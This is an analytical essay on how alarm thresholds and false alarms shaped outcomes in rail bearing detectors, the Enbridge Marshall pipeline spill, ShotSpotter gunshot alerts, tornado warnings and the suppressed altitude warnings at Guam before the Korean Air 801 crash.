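The FRA responded with recommendations, telling railroads that a detector's value depends on maintenance, on "safe thresholds" for acting on its readings and on strictly following the procedures after a reading. It did not specify the thresholds in that passage. It also inspected thousands of detectors on 28 railroads in a single year and assessed how the largest railroads' dispatching centers handle alarms, according to *FRA Report of East Pallestine Derailment recommends improvements in hot box detectors*, a trade-press article reposted on an investors' forum. Inspectors can tell a railroad that its detector is broken or that its staff ignored an alarm, but without a rule on thresholds they cannot cite it for setting the alarm too high.

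According to Roll Call (2024), the NTSB asked the FRA to set standards for the detectors and regulate how railroads respond to warnings of bearing failure, which investigators called the most common mechanical cause of train accidents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a proposed law, notes that the Transportation Department still does not require railroads to use detectors and has no rule on where to place them or when a train must stop.

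The FRA has meanwhile been removing rules. According to Progressive Railroading, it took 57 "deregulatory actions" in 2025 and planned to continue in 2026. In May 2026 it finalized 11 more deregulatory rules, announced in its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape* (2026). Neither figure is specific to detectors, but an agency with those priorities seems unlikely to write a costly new rule unless Congress tells it to.

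Congress has come close to requiring trackside detectors. Senators introduced a new version of the Railway Safety Act with that mandate on 24 February 2026 (*Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act*, 2026). In May, with President Trump's endorsement, a House committee added the measure to a large transportation bill. In July, the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee on public works, said she was leaning against attaching it to any extension of existing transportation law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). Democrats then won the Senate in November. Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, called the act "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*, 2026).

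The Senate committee's summary presents the act as requiring technology that could have prevented the derailment. It says that three detectors recorded the bearing getting hotter and that "despite these warnings" company policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. This is slightly misleading, because the crew received no warning from the first two detectors. The technology was already in place, but a rule about when to stop, or a detector in the 19-mile gap, might have made a difference.

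A spacing rule could fail in the same way as the railroads' promise. *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2026*, a page on a railroad enthusiasts' site, describes the bill as requiring detectors an average of 15 miles apart, compared with a commonly cited spacing of 25. That would add many detectors on some lines and probably catch overheating bearings that now go unnoticed. But if the average were the only requirement, Norfolk Southern could have left all three detectors where they were on the line through East Palestine.

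The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, opposes the act. Its president, Ian Jefferies, said that 2025 was the safest year in the history of freight rail on several measures, including accidents caused by equipment, and credited private investment and "data-driven safety practices – not static federal mandates", according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. He has a point about static mandates, since a temperature fixed by law could become outdated as detectors improve, just as the best fixed COVID-19 thresholds of 2021 did in 2022. But a good safety record across the industry can't show whether a threshold is set correctly, because the accidents that would reveal a bad one are rare. The industry could have the same record even if the threshold were too high for every bearing like the one at East Palestine.

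### Seventeen hours of pipeline alarms

American law treats oil pipeline alarms quite differently, and an accident in Michigan shows a problem that such rules need to address. At 5:58 p.m. on Sunday, 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland near Marshall. The first six high-priority alarms sounded within five minutes, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. They reached the control center in Edmonton, Alberta, but the controllers there decided that something other than a rupture had caused them.

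The pipe had broken during the last stages of a planned shutdown, when controllers expect pressure to fall. Low pressure can cause column separation, in which a pocket of vapor forms in the pipe and interrupts the column of oil. The instruments can then show an imbalance that looks like a leak. Controllers usually respond by pumping more oil until the pocket closes. If the pipe has burst, the extra oil spills out through the hole.

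The events of that night, in local time, were as follows:

1. Around 8 p.m., the first shift went home. They did not tell their replacements about the six alarms, which had already cleared from the screens.
2. At 4 a.m. on Monday, the second shift restarted the line. Alarms rang at 4:12, 4:16 and 4:22, and three more sounded between 4:36 and 4:57.
3. At about 5 a.m., the controllers shut the line down again. Later in the shift they started it a second time.
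4. At 11:17 a.m., with a third shift on duty, somebody from outside the company telephoned the emergency line to report the rupture.

More than 17 hours had passed. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped and that Enbridge pumped 81% of it into the broken line during the two restarts. If the controllers had left the line shut, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. The oil reached the Kalamazoo River, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB finished its report.

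Keeping the line shut would have done fairly little harm. It was already down for a planned stop, so if there was no rupture, waiting would have meant a late delivery and a trip to inspect the pipe. A controller who thought there was even a small chance of a rupture had good reason to wait. But the controllers do not seem to have weighed the two possibilities. They settled on an explanation early and then read each new alarm as evidence for it. The National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, found that they repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and did not follow approved procedures.

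Enbridge had made the same mistake in March 1991, when one of its lines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. According to the NTSB's account, quoted in The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site, staff in Edmonton attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. In response, Enbridge required controllers to shut a line down if they could not resolve a problem within ten minutes. In 2010, controllers kept pumping for about 48 minutes after the first alarm of the first restart. The Tyee also reports that a regional manager who knew why the ten-minute rule existed approved a third restart.

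The ten-minute limit was a sensible rule because it took the decision away from people who were sure they understood the alarms. Norfolk Southern's analyst had no such instruction. However, controllers and managers could set the ten-minute limit aside, and the NTSB criticized the control center for tolerating departures from procedure.

### The federal rule on pipeline alarms

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) published a rule on pipeline control rooms in December 2009, seven months before the rupture. Its alarm provisions were not yet mandatory, so the spill did not test them. The rule, summarized by PHMSA (2009), covers controllers' roles, training and fatigue as well as alarms. It applies to operators who run their lines through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), computer systems that collect readings from distant equipment and let a controller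 operate it.

The text, in section 195.446 of the federal pipeline regulations as published by the eCFR, the government's online edition, requires each operator to have a written alarm management plan. Under the plan, the operator must do the following:

- Review its safety-related alarms by a process that ensures they are accurate and support safe operation.
- Identify, at least once a month, any safety-related points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, been taken off the system's regular scan, or carried manually entered values for longer than maintenance or operations required.
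- Verify that alarm set points (the values that trigger them) and descriptions are correct whenever it calibrates or changes the instruments, and at least once a year.
- Review the plan itself every year to determine whether it works.
- Check every year how much activity each controller has to deal with, so that controllers have time to analyze alarms and react to them.

Operators may leave up to 15 months between yearly checks. Pipeline Performance Group (2019), a consultancy that trains control-room staff, turns the requirements into questions for operators. The first is what they are measuring to determine whether their plan is effective. This is hard to answer for an operator that has never had a rupture, because it has not seen how its alarms perform during one.

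The monthly review addresses a problem that the other cases share. Inhibiting an alarm is a form of tuning, and the alarm can stay inhibited long after the repair that prompted it. Pipeline operators must find these changes every month, and a regulator can ask for the results. A similar record would have helped the panel that reviewed GPHIN determine when the way managers approved Alerts changed.

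If a similar rule had covered Norfolk Southern, the yearly workload check would have applied to the desk in Atlanta. An inspector could have asked whether one analyst had time for the alerts he received in 12 hours, and the company might have hired another analyst or sent him fewer alerts. The monthly review could also have helped, because too many false alarms can make people slower to respond. But neither would have stopped the train at Salem without a change to the procedure that told the analyst only to monitor.

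The pipeline rule also lets the company choose the most important number, the alarm set point. *Control Room Management Educational Program July 2015* (Alday, 2015) quotes PHMSA's definition of an alarm as a signal that equipment or processes are outside "operator-defined, safety-related parameters". When the company verifies a set point, it checks that the equipment has the value it chose. The check can catch a technician's typing error or a setting that somebody changed and forgot to restore, but not a value that was too high from the beginning.

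One advantage of applying PHMSA's pipeline approach to railroads is that the regulator would not have to set a temperature for stopping trains before anyone knows the best one. Each railroad would instead have to write down its thresholds, count its false alarms and check its analysts' workload. If the FRA also required railroads to inspect a sample of bearings with readings between 90°F and 170°F, it would begin to collect the evidence that the NTSB said was missing.

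## Gunshot sensors and the emergency calls that waited

Starting in 2017, when street microphones in parts of Chicago detected an apparent gunshot, dispatchers gave the alert the same priority as a phone call about an immediate threat to someone's life. Once the microphones covered 12 of the city's 22 police districts, there were about 70 alerts a day. Officers investigating an alert couldn't answer other calls, and people in those districts who phoned for help waited longer.

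Unlike a hot bearing alarm, which stops only the train it concerns, a gunshot alert takes up officers who serve a whole district, so it can delay help for people who have nothing to do with the shot.

### From a bang to a patrol car

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a system made by the California company SoundThinking. The company has more than 170 police departments as customers, according to a letter that SoundThinking (2024) sent to New York City's comptroller. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes the usual path of an alert:

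1. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up a loud, sudden sound.
2. The company's software works out where the sound came from and whether it could be a gunshot.
3. A company employee listens to the recording and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound.
4. An analyst in a police district's support center reports the alert to the city's dispatch office.
5. A dispatcher sends officers to search for victims, suspects and evidence.

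The system locates a gunshot mainly by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. The possible locations form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot came from where the two cross. SoundThinking blamed noise and dense buildings for some of the gunshots it missed in Manhattan.

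The employee in the third step has about a minute and a good deal of discretion. The Associated Press obtained a confidential company document that lets reviewers overrule the software, which they did 10% of the time by the company's account in 2021. The criteria include whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether its image on the screen resembles "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether the reviewer is completely certain. SoundThinking regards human review as a useful check on the software, but it also makes the threshold depend partly on the reviewer's judgment, which the police cannot inspect.

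| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which neighborhoods to cover | police department |
| Where each microphone goes | company (New York's police don't know the exact positions) |
| Which sounds reach a reviewer | company's software |
| Which sounds become alerts | company's reviewers |
| How urgently officers respond | police department |

In Chicago, an internal police order of July 2017 gave every alert the priority of a gun crime in progress. In 2018 the city signed a three-year, $33 million contract without inviting bids, adopting the terms of a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had signed the year before. Chicago extended its contract in December 2020, eight months before the Inspector General reported on what the alerts had led to.

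### How many alerts are gunshots

The Inspector General found that officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun after 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or 9.1%. The share is 10.9% without the 8,346 alerts for which officers recorded no outcome.

New York's comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, used a broader definition. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, counts a shooting as confirmed if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or an eyewitness, made an arrest at the scene, or had a call about it to 911, the emergency number. In the eight months that the auditors sampled, 8% to 20% of alerts passed this test. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts:

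| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

SoundThinking replied that a shot may leave no evidence. It said revolvers don't eject their casings, people who fire from cars leave the casings inside, victims run away and witnesses refuse to talk. It attached recordings of what it considers obvious gunfire that the police had never confirmed. The company is right that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false alarm, so the system's precision that month was somewhere between 13% and 95%. Neither the company nor the police can say where in that range it fell. The police do not record whether detectives later confirm a shooting that the first officers could not.

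ShotSpotter's maker claims 97% accuracy. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned, confirmed that figure for 2019 to 2021 and found that 0.36% of alerts were for gunfire that never happened. Both figures count an error only if a police department reports it and the company agrees. An officer who finds an empty street usually has nothing definite to report. Edgeworth removed the departments that reported least and found that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but this test would miss the problem if most departments rarely report errors. The New York police classed 5% of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, about 14 times Edgeworth's 0.36%. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), a group of software experts, argue that customers' error reports are no substitute for rigorous testing.

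SoundThinking also argues that without sensors the police would never learn about most gunfire. The usual evidence is a 2016 study by the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, which found that only about 12% of gunfire in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. But the study used ShotSpotter's detections as its count of gunfire. If half of those detections had been fireworks that nobody reported as shots, the true share would have been about 25%.

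### A target that ignores false alarms

New York's contract requires the company to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and to locate it within 25 meters, with exceptions for silenced and very small guns. The police measure this every month in each borough:

performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

If the company scores below 90% in a borough in two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of its fees there. In Manhattan in February 2022, it published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others, so it scored 105/135, or 78%. With the same 30 misses, it would have needed 270 alerts to reach 90%. The extra 165 would not have to be gunshots, so a reviewer could meet the target by publishing alerts for firecrackers. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the company can lose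 money over missed shootings, while false alarms take up police patrol time.

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns against the system, calls it "absolutely false" that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts. The company may have such liability under other contracts, but New York's formula has no term for false alerts.

The formula also counts every alert but counts a missed shooting only if the police confirmed it. If a fifth of Manhattan's alerts that February were confirmed shootings, the highest rate in the auditors' sample, the system would have detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, a sensitivity of 41%. February was Manhattan's worst month of 2022, and by early 2023 all five boroughs were scoring above 90% on the contract's formula.

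### Longer waits for other callers

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how the alerts affected other emergency calls in Chicago. After a district got sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The paper's August 2024 draft reports almost the same results for all urgent calls.

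The two economists used the fact that twelve districts got sensors at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, while ten never did. If the wait rises from four minutes to six in a district with new sensors and from four to five elsewhere, their method, difference-in-differences, attributes only the extra minute to the sensors. It assumes that without the sensors, waits would have changed by the same amount in both places.

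The draft covers 3.6 million calls from 2016 to 2022 that the city classed as Priority 1, its category for imminent threats to life, injury or major damage. The table shows how much longer callers waited, on average, once their district had sensors.

| | Average wait | Added wait, all days | Days with more officers | Days with fewer officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to dispatch | 4 min 42 s | 64 s | 35 s | 85 s |
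| Call to arrival | 12 min 51 s | 103 s | 60 s | 138 s |

The delays fit the explanation that the alerts took officers away from calls. They were longer when fewer officers were working. Officers arrived about as quickly as before between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were few alerts, but nearly three minutes later than before from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m.

Only 2.5% of urgent calls had led to an arrest, so the 9% fall means about one fewer arrest for every 440 calls. Officers were also slightly more likely to report finding nobody at the scene. Police arrived at medical emergencies 69 seconds later. The delay matters most when an ambulance crew has to wait for officers because the scene may be dangerous, but the study does not show how often that happened.

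Topper and Ferrazares tested their result in several ways. Waits in the two groups of districts showed no sign of diverging in the year before the sensors arrived. The delays remained when they left out any one district, the pandemic year 2020, or calls about shots fired. Chicago had opened the support centers that relay alerts about ten weeks before the sensors on average, and less than a week before in two districts. Accounting for those centers made the estimated delays slightly longer.

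The result is uncertain partly because officers failed to record an arrival time for about 45% of the calls, although the dispatch times are complete. When the economists compared only the 12 districts that got sensors, the estimates stayed positive but became much less precise. The result therefore relies on the comparison with ten generally less violent districts, where waits might have changed differently after 2020 for other reasons.

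The size of the effect is also hard to explain fully. Each alert occupied about three officers for about 20 minutes at the scene, so alerts used roughly 75 hours of police time a day. That is only about 0.5% of the hours that officers in the 12 districts worked, though many alerts came at night, and a caller's wait depends on who is free at that moment. The draft estimates that each extra alert in a district added six seconds to the average dispatch time that day. Over about 73 urgent calls, that adds up to seven minutes of waiting, which is plausible. But at that rate, the six alerts a day in a typical district would add 36 seconds, little more than half of the 64-second delay. Either waits grow faster than the number of alerts, or something else slowed the police too. SoundThinking says the claim that its system slows 911 response is "not true".

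### How a purchase reordered police work

Before the sensors, police spent no time on gunshots that nobody reported. Afterwards, alerts put those gunshots in the same queue as urgent calls from the public. In an interview reprinted in Miller's *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (2024), Topper described a 911 call as a citizen in distress asking the police for help. The caller can tell a dispatcher that somebody is bleeding or that the attacker has left, while an alert gives a location and a number of rounds. Chicago gave alerts top priority whether or not anyone was hurt.

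People with Priority 2 calls, where quick action might still affect the outcome, also waited longer. The police had decided to treat gunfire as urgent, which is easy to defend. But this gave the same number of officers more top-priority jobs, so a person reporting a fight waited another minute, a delay the police don't seem to have chosen.

The alerts also affected how officers saw a neighborhood. The Inspector General read a sample of 72 reports of street stops that mentioned the system but did not match a specific alert in the records. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. In one case, officers patted down a man who had shouted obscenities at them, partly because of "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby, and found no weapon. A neighborhood without microphones can't get this kind of reputation, however much gunfire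 it has, because it produces no alerts.

### What faster arrival achieves

Police usually reach gunfire sooner with the sensors. In New York in June 2023, officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police department argues that the real gain is greater because people hesitate before calling. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a similar result from Camden, New Jersey, where police responded in 3.7 minutes instead of 5.4. However, the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reports that researchers found no meaningful effect in Detroit and mixed results in St. Louis.

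A study of Chicago and Kansas City led by the criminologist Eric Piza found faster response times, more success in locating victims and more evidence recovered, but no reduction in gun crime and no increase in arrests, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024). Topper and Ferrazares also found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of gun victims. The Inspector General cites a study of 68 large counties from 1999 to 2016 that found no significant effect on gun homicides.

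Faster arrival could still save people who have already been shot. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system helps save about 85 gunshot victims a year. The Chicago results don't rule this out, because they count survivors as victims too. The county study is harder to reconcile with the estimate, though the number of lives saved in each place might be too small to detect.

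The sensors matter most when nobody calls 911. Nobody called about 33 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. Patrols spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 33 shootings wounded someone and what the patrols would otherwise have done, but the audit includes neither.

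Sensors may also lead people to call 911 less often. The Inspector General cites a St. Louis study in which 911 reports of gunfire fell by about 30% after installation, while police responses to gunfire rose by 80%. The Ford School attributes a drop in calls to less reporting, not less gunfire. If people assume the sensors will alert the police, the police lose witnesses who could have described the shooter.

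### What cities decided

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024 and switched off the sensors. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police then responded to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire 4.2 minutes faster, on average, in areas where sensors had been installed. This supports the displacement finding, but the improvement is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attribute to the system, so other changes must have contributed.

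In New York, Comptroller Brad Lander advised the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The police refused, saying the loss of the system could endanger the public. In February 2025 he declined to register the renewal, but on procedural grounds. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the new agreement changed the original terms too much. SoundThinking said Lander had objected to an optional fourth year, which the police had requested.

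Other cities looked for evidence earlier. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* contrasts the audits in Chicago and New York, which came after years of use, with a review in Portland, Oregon, before installation and an academic evaluation of a pilot in Durham, North Carolina. A pilot lets a city measure how long other callers wait before it commits to a system, and decide beforehand what officers must record at each alert. In Chicago, the Inspector General found the police records too poor to judge whether the system was worth its cost.

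A city can also keep the sensors and change the priority of their alerts. Researchers at Duke University evaluated the system in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and found that alerts without a matching 911 call led police to fewer victims and less evidence, particularly when the microphones picked up only a few rounds. In *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice suggests giving lower priority to single-shot alerts that no caller has confirmed. Other callers would then wait less, but someone wounded by a single shot that nobody reported might wait longer for help.

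## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

Chicago's police had orders to treat every gunshot alert as urgent, so false alarms took up their time whether or not they believed the alerts. Most people who receive alerts have more choice. After many false alarms, they may ignore the next alert, answer it late, switch the system off, or raise its threshold.

People often use "alert fatigue" to describe ignoring alerts, answering them late, and raising the threshold for issuing them, but each response leaves different evidence. An ignored alert usually stays in a log. A late answer shows up only if somebody records the time. If an agency raises a threshold, the alerts it no longer issues leave no record.

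### Ignored alerts and full queues

Doctors dismiss 49% to 96% of the unsafe-drug warnings they get from prescribing software, according to earlier research cited in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026). The paper also cites false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for patient monitors.

Override rates like these don't prove fatigue, because a doctor who overrides a false warning has made the right decision. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, of which ten are correct. A doctor who reads them all carefully will override 90, while one who dismisses them without reading will override 100. The two doctors differ only in how they treat the ten correct warnings, which an override rate does not separate from the rest. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* assumes that override rates closely approximate false-alert rates. If that is true, doctors are judging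 the warnings well and there is no fatigue to explain.

Security teams that watch computer networks for intruders have a similar problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, proposes a measurable definition of alert fatigue. Fatigue begins when measures such as the share of harmless events flagged or the share of alerts left without a decision pass limits that each site sets. The survey also cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst there who examined 100 alerts a day would see one linked to a real attack about once every 100 working days.

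That probably affects her attention. But the survey's definition is based on workload, not attention. If 1,000 alerts arrive and she has time for 100, she will leave 90% undecided however attentive she is. The Norfolk Southern analyst who missed the alert about the hot bearing was busy with more urgent ones, and nothing suggests that he had stopped believing the alerts. The distinction matters because a second analyst would help with a full queue but would soon be as tired of false alarms as the first.

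To show that false alarms cause people to ignore alerts, researchers have to compare how people respond to *true* alerts after many false alarms and after few.

### What laboratory experiments can isolate

In a laboratory, researchers know which alerts are true and can control how many are false. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) had people look for military targets in a drone simulator while an automatic detector looked for the same targets. They examined the effects of the detector's reliability and its threshold. A public agency can rarely run such an experiment, because it would have to make its warnings worse on purpose.

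Psychologists who run such experiments distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means feeling safe while the system is silent. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance, but operators hear every false alarm and learn of a miss only if they find the target themselves or suffer the consequences. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on people who do one task while an automated aid helps them with another, notes that dependence on an aid may change with how obvious its errors are. This is one reason to expect false alarms to damage trust more than misses do, at least until a miss causes a disaster.

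The same paper reports that an aid more reliable than the person alone improves their joint performance, though by less than if the person always followed it. People depend on the aid less as its reliability falls. Below a reliability of about 0.75, however, they may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it, a point for which the paper cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. This is almost the reverse of fatigue, because people trust a poor aid for too long.

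The figure of 0.75 corresponds to an aid that catches 75% of problems and wrongly flags 25% of harmless events. If half of all events are problems, as they might be in an experiment, 75% of its alerts are correct. If only 1% are problems, then among 1,000 events the aid flags about 7.5 of the ten problems and 247.5 of the 990 harmless events, so about 3% of its alerts are correct. A benefits office where problems are this rare would therefore get a much smaller share of correct alerts than the laboratory did, even from an equally reliable aid.

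The comparison with "no aid" does not always apply outside the laboratory. In the drone experiment, people could look for the targets themselves, but a train crew can't see that a bearing 100 cars back is overheating, so even a poor detector may be better than none.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

The best field evidence comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service has kept records of both warnings and tornadoes for decades. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, was about 75% around 2010.

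In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect appeared whether they measured the share over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods.

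The effect is strikingly large, but the study measured casualties, not behavior. Its explanation is that people who had heard many false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Areas with many false alarms could also be more dangerous for some other reason the regression did not capture.

Surveys of residents' behavior have produced mixed results. Trainor et al. (2015) found that false-alarm rates predicted how people responded to warnings, and that family characteristics and planning mattered too. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio.

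Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought the warnings were accurate. One possible explanation is that residents and forecasters count false alarms differently. If a tornado passes five miles away, a resident who saw no damage may call the warning false, while the forecaster counts it as correct. Another is that people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

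These surveys weaken the simplest account of fatigue, in which people learn the false-alarm rate and adjust their behavior to it. They do not refute the casualty results, because people may describe their precautions inaccurately, and a drop in the number who take shelter could increase deaths even if it is too small for a survey to detect.

### How forecasters raised their threshold

In 2011 the National Weather Service warned of 70% of US tornadoes before they formed. In each year from 2013 to 2016 it warned of only about half. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) concludes that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, not that they had become less skilled.

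Brooks and Correia reached this conclusion with signal detection theory, which separates the quality of a warning system from its threshold. In this model, a forecaster scores each storm on the strength of the evidence for a tornado and issues a warning if the score reaches the threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than other storms, but the two groups overlap. Better radar moves the groups apart, so forecasters can reduce both misses and false alarms. With the same radar, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

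Suppose forecasters consider 1,000 storms, of which 100 produce tornadoes. One in ten is also the share that Brooks and Correia assume, though they call it arbitrary. Suppose too that the average scores of the two groups are 1.2 standard deviations apart, which is within their estimated range for 2008 to 2011. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a threshold that catches 70 tornadoes and one that catches 50 give these results:

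| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned in advance | 70 | 50 |
| Tornadoes not warned in advance | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 225 | 104 |
| False-alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |

The higher threshold more than halves the number of false alarms, but the false-alarm ratio falls by only nine points because there are also fewer correct warnings. The model predicts this pattern, with detection changing about twice as much as the ratio. An official who watched only the ratio would think the change had achieved little.

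In this example, forecasters avoid about six false alarms for each additional tornado they fail to warn of in advance. The higher threshold is therefore better if a missed tornado is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated how harmful each error is, and without such estimates nobody could calculate whether the exchange was worthwhile.

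Their evidence that the threshold moved is indirect, because forecasters do not write down a score for each storm. Glahn (2005), commenting on an earlier study in which Brooks used the same method, noted that Brooks had offered his conclusions as a possible interpretation of the plotted results. But other explanations for the 2012 change are weak. Tornadoes in the years before and after had similar strengths and durations. The years after 2011 had few large outbreaks, which would normally mean more misses and more false alarms, but the false-alarm ratio fell. The NWS had not been under the same pressure to reduce false alarms for severe thunderstorms, and its warnings for those storms showed little or no change in 2012.

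After the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, critics called for fewer false alarms. The higher threshold for issuing warnings spread across the country within about a year. The default length of a warning fell from 45 to 30 minutes at the same time, which also reduced detection, though Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold more important.

Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, rated 0 or 1 on the damage scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The NWS had been warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3. According to Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, the government's goals for detection, false alarms and lead time are the same whatever a tornado's intensity, so missing a weak tornado hurts an office's detection score as much as missing a violent one.

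People also had less time to prepare. When the NWS did warn in advance, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016. Earlier work by Simmons and Sutter suggested that lead times beyond about 15 minutes save few additional lives, so the harm may have been small. But an average of 15.6 minutes includes many warnings that gave people less time.

It is not clear that raising the threshold saved lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the NWS could not reduce casualties by detecting fewer tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, though Simmons also told The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms had merit. On the study's estimate, the agency could save lives only by improving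 its forecasts.

### The warning that the FAA switched off at Guam

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, crashed into a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, a US territory. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a system at Guam that should have warned controllers that the plane was too low, but the agency had suppressed nearly all of the system's alerts because too many were false.

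The minimum safe altitude warning system compares each plane's altitude with the lowest safe altitude for its position. If the plane is too low, or soon will be, the controller sees and hears an alert and can tell the crew. The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993 FAA staff prepared new settings that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles, which left only a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the runway and covering less than 4% of the original area.

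The change took effect in February 1995. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical center reportedly agreed to it as a temporary measure until they found a better way to reduce the nuisance alerts. Nobody documented the agreement. FAA rules allowed a facility to suppress these alerts temporarily but called for a brief written report. When investigators asked why the change was made, the FAA could not give specific reasons. The panel that reviewed GPHIN had the same difficulty finding out why Canada's Alerts were paused.

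FAA inspectors recorded the suppression in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. In April 1996 the FAA installed new software with the same settings. A year later, inspectors visited again and did not mention the suppression.

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes a simulation of the flight with the system's original settings. The system would have issued an alert 64 seconds before the crash, as the plane passed through 1,700 feet. The radar controller had already told the crew to switch to the airport tower's frequency, so he would have had to call the tower controller, who would then have had to call the plane. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

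That conclusion depends on everyone reacting promptly. When the alert would have sounded, the radar controller was talking to a control center in Oakland, and the call lasted another eight seconds. He had also stopped monitoring the flight, though a sound might well have drawn his attention back to it. A separate, cruder system at Guam, which the FAA had not suppressed, did display a warning, but it was silent and appeared only six seconds before the crash.

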